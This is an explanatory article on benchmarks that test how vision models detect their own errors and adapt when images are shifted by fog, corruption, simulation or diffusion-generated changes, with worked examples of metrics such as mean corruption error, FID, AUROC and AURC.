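# Benchmarks for error detection and adaptation in vision models under controlled image shifts

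## What these benchmarks test

Vision models are programs that learn from labelled images to name what a picture shows or to draw boxes around the objects in it. They tend to lose accuracy when used on images that differ from the ones they learned from. To study this loss, researchers have built benchmarks that take a model trained under known conditions and change its test images in controlled, recorded ways. The benchmarks measure error detection, which is deciding without the correct label whether a given prediction is wrong, and adaptation, which is regaining accuracy without anyone labelling new images.

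An object detector is a vision model that draws labeled boxes around objects. If a drone's detector was trained on aerial photographs of clear days, it may miss some cars in fog and label a truck "bus". The output has the same format as before, so an operator has no obvious reason to distrust it. To flag the wrong boxes, the system needs a signal, computed from the image or the model, that differs between right and wrong predictions. To recover, it has to adjust the model or its outputs using only unlabeled foggy images, or switch to a model that works better in fog.

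Image corruption can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven detectors, all trained on clean aerial photographs, on corrupted versions of the test photographs. RoI Transformer scored 76.1 out of 100 on the clean test set and an average of 49.2 across five strengths of synthetic fog. (The score is average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects or draws fewer false boxes.) ReDet scored 76.7 on the clean set and 63.1 in fog, so a clear-weather score can be a poor guide to performance in fog.

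Labelled images from the new conditions would help a great deal but are often unavailable. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of models examining a disaster area and of an aid organisation working in a remote place for which no training data existed.

### Which part of the data changes

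Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ describes how often each pairing of image and label turns up. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, define a distribution shift as a difference between this joint distribution in the source data (the data on which the model trained) and in the data it processes later. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

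$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and the common types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Fog is the standard example, because it changes how a car looks but not its correct label. In a label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A drone that moves from a shopping street to a motorway will film far more trucks and fewer pedestrians, but each truck will look much the same as before. New classes are a separate problem. If a tractor appears and the training labels did not include tractors, every answer the model can give is wrong.

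Benchmarks with controlled shifts mostly introduce covariate shift. Test-time adaptation methods change a deployed model or its outputs using unlabelled test images, and Xiao and Snoek report that the large majority of these methods also target covariate shift.

The most severe shifts do not strictly fit this definition. Fog thick enough to hide a car leaves a grey patch whose pixels no longer show whether a car is there, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed as well. Benchmark designers still keep the label of the clear original. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It added synthetic fog at ten levels to video of small drones filmed from the ground. At the heaviest level, a detector trained on clear video found 1% of the drones, while the same architecture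 trained on a mix of clear and foggy video found 25%. So at least a quarter of the drones were still recoverable from the pixels. It is unclear whether any method could have found the rest, and the better detector had trained on labelled foggy images, which are not available in test-time adaptation.

### Why researchers inject the shift themselves

Someone has to annotate every new photograph of real fog, whereas a foggy copy of a clear photograph keeps the boxes that annotators drew on the original. Synthetic datasets can therefore be much larger. *HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding vehicles in hazy drone images, has 600 photographs taken in real fog and 11,000 with synthetic haze.

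Photographs from a foggy day also differ from photographs of a clear day in traffic, light, season and often location, and a drop in accuracy mixes all of these together. In the benchmark by Levy Birkental and colleagues the same drones sit in the same positions in the same frames at every level, and only the fog varies. (Some other benchmarks mix several kinds of weather on purpose.)

Injected shifts can also be graded by severity, meaning how strong the shift is. The clear-trained detector in the same study found 92% of the drones in clear video, 75% at the lightest fog level, 38% at the third and 8% at the sixth. A test with only clear video and the heaviest fog would have returned 92% and 1%, without showing that most of the loss happens in fairly light fog.

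A drawback of controlled shifts is that the designer chooses what the model will encounter, whether by applying a suite of corruptions to clean photographs or by rendering scenes in a simulator. Levy Birkental and colleagues had no depth measurements for their video, so they simulated fog with a formula that makes it thickest at the centre of the frame, where most of the drones are because the camera operators were tracking them. When the team spread the fog evenly instead, the detector trained on clear images scored 11.4 out of 100 at the heaviest level (on a stricter form of average precision), against 2.2 with the centred fog. The shape of the decline was similar, but its severity depended heavily on a modelling choice that has little to do with weather.

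The colour of the fog is another such choice. Levy Birkental and colleagues fixed it at mid-grey for their main results, while Feng and colleagues drew values between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Brighter fog did more damage in a sensitivity check by Levy Birkental and colleagues. Two fog benchmarks can therefore test noticeably different things.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar images

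Error detection is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The two often agree, since models make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. They come apart in two of the four possible cases:

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image (a car on a clear day) | Neither monitor should flag it | Only an error detector should flag it |
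| Unfamiliar image (a car in fog) | Only an out-of-distribution detector should flag it | Both should flag it |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the difference between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors with a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training data is unfamiliar, but the classifier may well label it correctly. The usual scoring of out-of-distribution detectors rewards flagging that image, and also rewards letting through an ordinary bear that the classifier mistook for an ape. Jaeger and colleagues add that "outlier" is a subjective label under covariate shift. With graded fog, for example, nobody can say at which of ten levels a photograph stops belonging to the training distribution, but the model's answer is either right or wrong at every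 level.

The distinction between detecting fog and detecting errors matters more in light fog than in heavy fog. At the lightest fog level in the benchmark by Levy Birkental and colleagues, 87% of the clear-trained detector's boxes were still correct. A monitor that detected fog perfectly and discarded every box from a foggy frame would lose more than six correct boxes for each wrong one. At the heaviest level, only about 9% of the boxes were correct, so discarding them all would be nearly right. In clear video, about 3% of the boxes were wrong, and the monitor would catch none of them.

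*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested monitors on popular image datasets and reached a similar conclusion. Very good out-of-distribution detection results could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those results did not identify the one that caught errors best.

### Confidence, overlap and the counting of errors

Most error detectors start from a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is correct. The most common one comes from the softmax function. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total, which yields positive numbers that sum to 1. Raw scores of 2.0 for car, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for bus become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The model predicts "car", and its softmax confidence is 0.66. The simplest monitor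 flags every prediction whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

The softmax formula does not ensure that a model's confidence matches its probability of being right. Doubling all three raw scores raises the confidence to 0.86 without changing the ranking of the classes. A photograph of a tractor also gets numbers that sum to 1 across car, truck and bus. Many detectors include a "no object" class, but this helps only if the model assigns the tractor to it. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that the prediction probabilities of deep networks do not fully represent uncertainty and so cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict failures.

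Researchers also need a rule for when a detector's box is correct. They compare the box with the annotator's using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, for an IoU of 0.67. With an offset of 4 pixels, they share 60 and cover 140, and the IoU drops to 0.43. Under a common rule, a box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the annotator's box is at least 0.5.

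Three numbers then summarise the result. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low. Suppose a scene contains 20 vehicles:

| | Boxes | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
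| Fog | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fog, monitor discards 3 wrong boxes and 1 correct one | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fog, perfect monitor discards all 5 wrong boxes | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A truck with the label "bus" hurts twice here, as a wrong box and as a truck that the detector failed to find.

Discarding boxes raises precision whenever the discarded boxes are wrong more often than the rest. It cannot raise recall, because the number of real vehicles is fixed at 20 and discarding boxes never adds a correct one. Even the perfect monitor leaves recall at 0.25, because it cannot recover the 15 vehicles that the detector missed or mislabelled.

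Discarding a group of boxes raises F1 only if the share of correct boxes in the group is below half the current F1. In the fog example, that limit is 0.17. One in four of the boxes the imperfect monitor discarded was correct (0.25), so F1 fell even though precision improved.

In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) ran a detector trained on clear-weather images on simulated drone images with mixed weather. They then discarded the bounding boxes flagged as errors by a set of learned rules. Precision rose from 0.35 to 0.62, while recall fell from 0.27 to 0.25.

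Error detection can only flag predictions the model makes, so it can't catch a car that the drone's model misses in fog. Missed objects are a large part of the damage fog does. Levy Birkental and colleagues found that recall fell sharply, while the remaining boxes still fitted their targets well, with a mean IoU of about 0.75 at every fog level. Recovering recall requires adding or correcting boxes, either by adapting the model, consulting another model or asking a person.

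### The stages in order

A benchmark that covers both error detection and adaptation runs through six stages.

1. Researchers assemble source data with labels, under conditions they can describe, and hold part of it back. The held-back part shows how the model performs in its own conditions, where it also makes mistakes.
2. They train a model on the rest. Where the shifted images are edited copies, the originals must stay out of training. Levy Birkental and colleagues kept each clear video and all its foggy versions in the same split for this reason.
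3. They inject the shift into the test images and record its type and severity.
4. The model makes its predictions, and a monitor gives each one a confidence score or an error flag. If the monitor itself needs training, it learns from source data only.
5. An adaptation method receives the shifted images without labels and changes the model, its inputs or its outputs. Xiao and Snoek stress that this happens alongside prediction, on single images or small batches, without a large stock of new data to study beforehand.
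6. The researchers bring out the withheld labels and score everything: the original predictions, the flags and the adapted predictions.

Many benchmarks don't cover the full sequence from image shift to error detection and adaptation. The fog tests by He and colleagues and by Levy Birkental and colleagues include no separate error monitor or test-time adaptation. They measure only how much performance drops and whether different training or a different architecture reduces the drop.

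The order matters because using the correct labels before the last stage makes the task easier than it would be in practice. For example, Leiva, Ma and colleagues compared ways of combining several detectors on simulated aerial images in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026). They first removed every box that matched no real object, so the only errors left were boxes with wrong labels. This step requires the correct labels, which a drone in fog would not have. The scores therefore measure how well the methods deal with wrong labels, but not how well they would deal with boxes that match no real object.

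## How image shifts are made and graded

Benchmark designers can create a shift by altering the pixels of an existing photograph, rendering the scene in a simulator, or producing the image with a generative model. Each method keeps different parts of the image fixed and introduces its own artefacts. Severity scales also differ between benchmarks, so level 3 in one may be much harder than level 3 in another.

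### Corrupting existing photographs

The best-known set of corrupted photographs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote programs to apply 15 types of corruption at five severities each, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. They also released smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, made from the 32-by-32-pixel images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

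| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The severity number sets a parameter of the program, such as the spread of the random values in Gaussian noise or the resolution to which pixelation reduces the image. The object, its pose and the background stay the same, so any new mistake must come from the corruption.

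However, the programs have no information about the scene, so ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud texture laid over the photograph regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage too.

A fixed list of corruptions also encourages developers to prepare for those specific corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 types and supplied four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development. This seems to have worked only partly. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that training methods meant to improve general robustness helped because their altered training images resembled ImageNet-C.

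### Mean corruption error

Fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, so averaging raw error rates would give the hard corruption types more influence. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an early deep network for image classification. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15, are

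$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f .$$

Here is an invented example with only two corruption types:

| Error rate (%) | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, fog | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New model, fog | 24 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 245 |
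| Reference, brightness | 44 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 55 | 63 | 260 |
| New model, brightness | 24 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 33 | 41 | 156 |

The corruption errors are 245/350 = 70% for fog and 156/260 = 60% for brightness, and the mCE is 65%. This looks like a large gain in robustness, but the new model was already much better on clean images. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

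$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)} .$$

In the example, this gives (245 − 120)/(350 − 220) = 96% for fog and (156 − 120)/(260 − 220) = 90% for brightness, so the new model loses nearly as many points to corruption as the reference does.

Real models showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, was much more accurate on clean images, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was 76.7%. But its relative mCE was 105.0%, so by that measure corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 was a little worse than ResNet-50 on clean images, with an error of 25.6%, but better under corruption, with an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%.

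Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts only for how difficult each corruption type is for AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a small network with about the same clean error as AlexNet, had a corruption error of 97% on fog and 134% on JPEG compression. The denominators can also vary between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports that researchers have processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it takes its AlexNet numbers from another paper. A difference of a point or two between mCE values from separate papers may therefore mean little.

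### Corruptions that web-trained models have already seen

Noise and blur were new to classifiers trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many current models are trained on enormous collections of web images, including noisy and blurry ones. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images that looked like the benchmark's. They conclude that adding noise or blur no longer counts as a distribution shift for models trained on this kind of data.

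The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours, and another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines. The benchmark takes 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories and applies each distortion at five intensities, which gives just over 131,000 images. Model accuracy in the main comparison ranged from 19.2%, for an older network trained only on ImageNet, to 67.5%. The best of 19 human participants, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds, scored 55.2%.

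It is less clear whether web training has made ImageNet-C obsolete. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a model that learned to match web images with text. It correctly classified 66.7% of ordinary ImageNet images but an average of only 25.5% of the corrupted ones. Li and colleagues report much higher averages for modern models on ImageNet-C, generally near or above 60%, but many of those models were also trained on ImageNet's labels, while this version of CLIP was not.

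The evidence from Li and colleagues supports the view that ImageNet-C is a smaller shift than it used to be, and that a good score may partly reflect training on similar images. The claim that it is no longer a shift seems too strong, because if only a small share of a web collection is noisy, a test set in which every image is noisy still has a different distribution.

LAION-C avoids this problem but is less realistic. A drone's camera will never capture a scene made of bent vertical lines, so a LAION-C score gives some indication of how a model handles unfamiliar inputs in general but is of little use for predicting how it handles fog.

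### Rendering scenes in a simulator

A simulator renders weather as part of the scene and tracks the position of every object, so it can label the images automatically. Microsoft's AirSim, which runs in the game engine Unreal Engine, has a numerical intensity setting for each kind of weather. Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) used it to make *SimD3*, a set of 178,639 images for training and testing camera-based drone detectors. They could set fog, rain and snow to any intensity on a continuous scale, and they also chose the landscape, flight paths and time of day.

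*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) varies cloudiness, rain, fog, time of day, the number of vehicles and pedestrians, and camera orientation across about 2.5 million annotated driving frames from the CARLA simulator. Each frame has a numerical severity as well as a named condition that covers a range of severities. Conditions stay constant in 4,250 sequences and change gradually in another 600, for example from clear to foggy and back. Some of the changing sequences are ten or a hundred times longer than the basic length, so the same change in weather happens at different speeds. A method that adapts to slowly thickening fog may not keep up when fog appears suddenly.

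Sun and colleagues gave the constant-weather sequences random starting states, so a foggy sequence has different traffic from a clear one. They spread all combinations of conditions evenly across the sequences, so the traffic differences should roughly cancel out in averages. Unlike ImageNet-C, the sequences don't include a clear version of each foggy frame, although a simulator could render the same street in both conditions with every car in place.

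The main artefact is that every image looks simulated, including the clear ones. Pandat and colleagues note that models trained only on synthetic images often do worse on real ones. The automatic labels can also be incomplete. In part of SimD3, individual birds have annotations, but flocks, which come from a visual-effects tool, do not. If a user makes birds a target class, correctly detecting a bird in a flock counts as a false positive.

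Simulators also need a three-dimensional model of every object. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) says that PUG, a collection of photorealistic images rendered in Unreal Engine, and similar rendered benchmarks offer realism and continuous control but do not scale easily to many classes. It adds that some weather, particularly snow, is very hard to render with traditional methods.

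### Drawing the shift with a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matching the text appears. It can draw nearly any object without a 3D model. Earlier benchmarks mostly compared the output for "a picture of a dog" with the output for "a picture of a dog in snow". The shift is then either present or absent, with no levels in between, and the second picture may show a different dog in a different place.

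Dünkel and colleagues found a way to grade the change. They trained small sets of additional weights, known as LoRA adapters, that push the model's output from a class towards the same class under a given shift. The strength of the push is a number $s$:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the diffusion model and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the adapter. At $s = 0$ the model draws the ordinary dog, and as $s$ grows the snow gets heavier. Starting from the same random noise keeps the picture similar. The team also switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the steps, because the early steps settle the layout.

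CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon or pencil sketch, and six are weather conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Each class-shift pair needed its own adapter. The released set has 192,168 images, divided equally among the scales.

A corrupted photograph starts with a correct label, but a diffusion model asked for a dog may draw something else, especially when $s$ is large. A common check uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches the text "a picture of a dog" and discards poor matches. On hand-labelled images, this check removed 90% of those that no longer showed the class, but also 36% of those that did. The valid images it removed tended to be harder to classify, so classifiers looked more robust on the remaining images than they were.

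Dünkel and colleagues therefore combined four checks and removed any image that failed two of them. Two checks compare the image with text, and two compare it with the unshifted version of the same image, one of them using DINOv2, a model trained only on images. This filter removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones, and a user study found that about 1% of the final set did not show the intended class. The filter probably still skews the benchmark, because it is likely to exclude images that a person would recognise but that score poorly with both CLIP and DINOv2.

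Other artefacts are harder to filter out. Generated images differ from photographs even before any shift is applied, and ResNet-50 classified only 68% of the unshifted ones correctly when they were made with plain text prompts. Tuning the text input so that the images resembled ImageNet raised this to 74%. The diffusion model also reproduces associations from its training data. If most of its training images of dogs in snow also contained fir trees, it might add trees along with the snow, and either could cause a classifier's mistake. Dünkel and colleagues accept that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended shift alone.

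### Haze, cloud and satellite sensors

For aerial and satellite images, the physics of the atmosphere offers an alternative to generic noise. The standard formula for haze is

$$I = tJ + (1 - t)A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the brightness of a point in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the haze itself, $d$ the distance to the camera and $\beta$ the density of the haze. The share of light that gets through is $t$. Take a dark car with brightness 0.1 on a road with brightness 0.5, and haze with brightness 0.8. At a distance where half the light gets through, the car appears at 0.45 and the road at 0.65, so the contrast between them has halved from 0.4 to 0.2. At twice the distance, a quarter of the light gets through and the contrast is 0.1.

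Unlike haze, Gaussian noise has the same strength on near and distant cars. It also varies at random from pixel to pixel, so averaging over neighbouring pixels removes much of it. Averaging does not remove haze, but increasing the contrast can help until the camera's own noise hides the differences in brightness. A model that handles one well may therefore do badly with the other.

All the ground is at nearly the same distance from a satellite, so $t$ depends on the pattern of the cloud and very little on depth. Where the cloud is opaque, $t$ is zero and the pixel contains no information about the ground.

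Sensor noise has its own pattern too. Light arrives as individual photons, and the random variation in a count is about its square root. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 1%, and one that receives 100 varies by about 10%. Shadows are therefore relatively noisier than bright roofs, which noise of constant strength does not reproduce. (ImageNet-C includes this effect as shot noise.)

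*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) applied three families of physically motivated corruption, including cloud, to nine satellite and aerial datasets. It compared 16 pretrained image models, many of them trained on satellite images. All 16 got worse as severity increased, and a model's rank on clean images gave little indication of its rank at severity 3.

The same paper places shifts on a spectrum from near to far. An image of the same place from the same sensor, but through cloud, is a near shift, while a different region or sensor is a far one. The paper's corruptions cover only near shifts, since no formula turns an image of one region into an image of another. It also describes two other robustness benchmarks for such models, REOBench and EarthShift, which test them under dozens of shift conditions. Both report only accuracy, so neither shows whether a model's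 confidence falls when its accuracy does.

### Measuring the size of a shift

The simplest measure is the nominal severity, the level number the designer assigned. Equal steps in this number may not change the image by equal amounts. LAION-C's sticker distortion pastes 100, 200, 400, 600 or 1,200 small patches over the photograph at its five levels. According to Li and colleagues, these cover about 66%, 77%, 86%, 90% and 92% of the object. Doubling the number of patches from level 1 to 2 therefore hides about another 11% of the object, while doubling it from level 4 to 5 hides only about another 2%.

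In CNS-Bench, the scale $s$ multiplies a set of weights and has no physical unit. Dünkel and colleagues generated images of ten object categories in different weather and tested a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs of those categories. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with fog reducing it the most.

A drop in accuracy is closer to what users care about, but it depends on the model and the task. Sun and colleagues trained models for several tasks on clear-weather images from SHIFT and tested them in other conditions. The table shows scores out of 100 for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and for object detection:

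| Condition | Segmentation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Whether rain or fog is the bigger shift in SHIFT depends on the task. Rain lowered the segmentation score more than fog did, but fog lowered the detection score far more than rain, which reduced it by less than six points. Partly cloudy skies also lowered the segmentation score but barely changed the detection score.

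Models also differ in the severity at which they fail. In CNS-Bench's painting-style shift, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low severity and worse at high ones. If the benchmark had tested only one severity, the choice of severity would have determined which model ranked best. For this reason, Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each severity.

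The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) needs no labels. A pretrained network converts every image in two sets into a list of numbers, its features. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average features of the two sets and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. Then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

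where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Li and colleagues used FID to check that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Both benchmarks start from ImageNet photographs, which already differ from typical web images, so part of each distance is not due to the corruption. The difference between the two distances is therefore more informative than either one alone.

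FID compares whole sets of images, so it can miss changes to individual images. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the clean set, and a shift changes it by 1 in every image. If the feature rises in every image, the FID is 1. If it rises in a random half of the images and falls in the rest, the average stays at 0, the standard deviation becomes 1.41, and the FID is only 0.17.

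FID also depends on the network that computes the features, so values from different networks are not comparable. Because FID doesn't use labels, it can't distinguish a change of background from a change that hides the object. A lower FID sometimes accompanies higher accuracy. When Dünkel and colleagues tuned their text input, the FID between generated images and ImageNet fell from 33.8 to 27.1 and ResNet-50's accuracy rose. But LAION-C has an overall FID of about 70, and accuracy on it ranges from 19% to 68% across models.

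### When the label does not survive

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities in ImageNet-C as running from "negligible to pulverizing". At the highest severities, it may be impossible to determine the label from the image. No adaptation method can correct the predictions on such images, and an error detector that flags all of them is working correctly.

One way to find out how much remains is to train a model on the exact corruption. Li and colleagues did this with a large vision transformer and more than 336,000 distorted training images. These are its accuracies at the highest intensity for four of the six distortions, where random guessing would score about 6%:

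| Distortion at level 5 | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched (shifted image segments and colours) | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 56.6 | 92.5 |

The first column shows again that shifts at the same level are not equally hard. With vertical lines, the original model was close to guessing, but the trained model got 90% right, so nearly all of the information was still there. With mosaics, the trained model still failed on about half the images, and it is unclear whether better training would have helped. The test gives only a lower limit on what is recoverable, as with the fog-trained drone detector of Levy Birkental and colleagues.

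The cues a trained model uses also matter. When stickers cover 92% of an object, a model might still answer "boat" because water is visible at the edges of the picture. Li and colleagues think background cues like this explain some of the results in which models beat people. In these cases the label can be recovered only from the background, which would be of little use to a detector that has to draw a box around the boat.

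A shift can also make the label wrong while the object remains clearly visible. In CNS-Bench's cartoon style, many classifiers failed abruptly at a scale of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some may have predicted "comic book", an ImageNet class. The benchmark counts this as an error, though a person might consider it a reasonable description of the picture.

Heavy cloud can hide the ground in satellite images, which raises the same difficulty as heavy fog. Lehmann and colleagues count their corruptions as covariate shift only to the extent that the label remains recoverable. At the highest cloud severity, mean accuracy fell to 15%. Their classification datasets have 10 to 45 classes, so random guessing would score about 2% to 10%. Some of the loss may come from models handling cloud badly and some from cloud hiding the ground, and accuracy alone does not separate the two.

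Very small changes leave little doubt about the correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames with slight changes, such as a gradual tilt or a slide of one pixel at a time. The score is how often the model's prediction changes. On sequences that gradually rescale the image, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

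## How error flags are scored

Most monitors give each prediction a confidence score without yet setting a threshold for flagging errors. Benchmarks therefore measure how well the scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones. For an object detector, each box counts as one prediction, so the ranking leaves out any vehicles the detector misses.

For example, a detector might draw four boxes, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. According to the labels, the boxes are correct, wrong, correct and wrong, in that order. The ranking measures below use only this order, while the later calibration measures also use the confidence values.

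### AUROC for errors

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is computed by lowering the threshold to accept one more box at a time. Each step plots the share of all correct boxes accepted so far (vertical axis) against the share of all wrong boxes accepted so far (horizontal axis). Here, the first and third of the four boxes are correct, and the second and fourth are wrong. The curve therefore rises to 0.5, moves right to 0.5, rises to 1, and moves right to 1. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

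Comparing pairs gives the same number, since the correct box has the higher confidence in three of the four pairings of a correct box with a wrong one (0.9 against 0.8, 0.9 against 0.5, and 0.6 against 0.5, but not 0.6 against 0.8). AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction is ranked above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

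Papers on out-of-distribution detection also report an AUROC, but theirs measures how well a monitor separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Ties can also come from rounding. When one raw score is far above the others, the computer may round the softmax confidence to exactly 1, and all such predictions are then tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that an accurate vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.949 when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers, but only 0.859 with the usual 32 bits. A new method could appear to beat softmax confidence by 0.09 just because rounding created ties in the baseline's scores.

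### Risk, coverage and the areas under their curves

AUROC ignores how many errors there are. Selective prediction brings them in by accepting the predictions above a threshold and withholding the rest. Coverage is the share accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. This table accepts the four boxes one by one:

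| Boxes accepted | Coverage | Wrong boxes accepted | Selective risk | Selective risk with the best order | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0/2 = 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.333** | **0.208** | **0.25** |

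The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk, here (0 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.5)/4 = 0.333. With $N$ predictions in falling order of confidence, and $e_i = 1$ if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i .$$

AURC measures how often accepted predictions are wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and the expected AURC of random scores equals the model's error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses this formula. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines instead, which gives 0.271 for the same four boxes. The difference shrinks as the list grows, but it's a reason not to compare values across papers that test on few images.

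Even a perfect monitor would get an AURC above zero here, because half the boxes are wrong and full coverage accepts all of them. The best order puts both correct boxes first and has an AURC of 0.208. Excess AURC is the monitor's AURC minus this minimum, 0.333 − 0.208 = 0.125. This is the most that a better ranking could have lowered the AURC.

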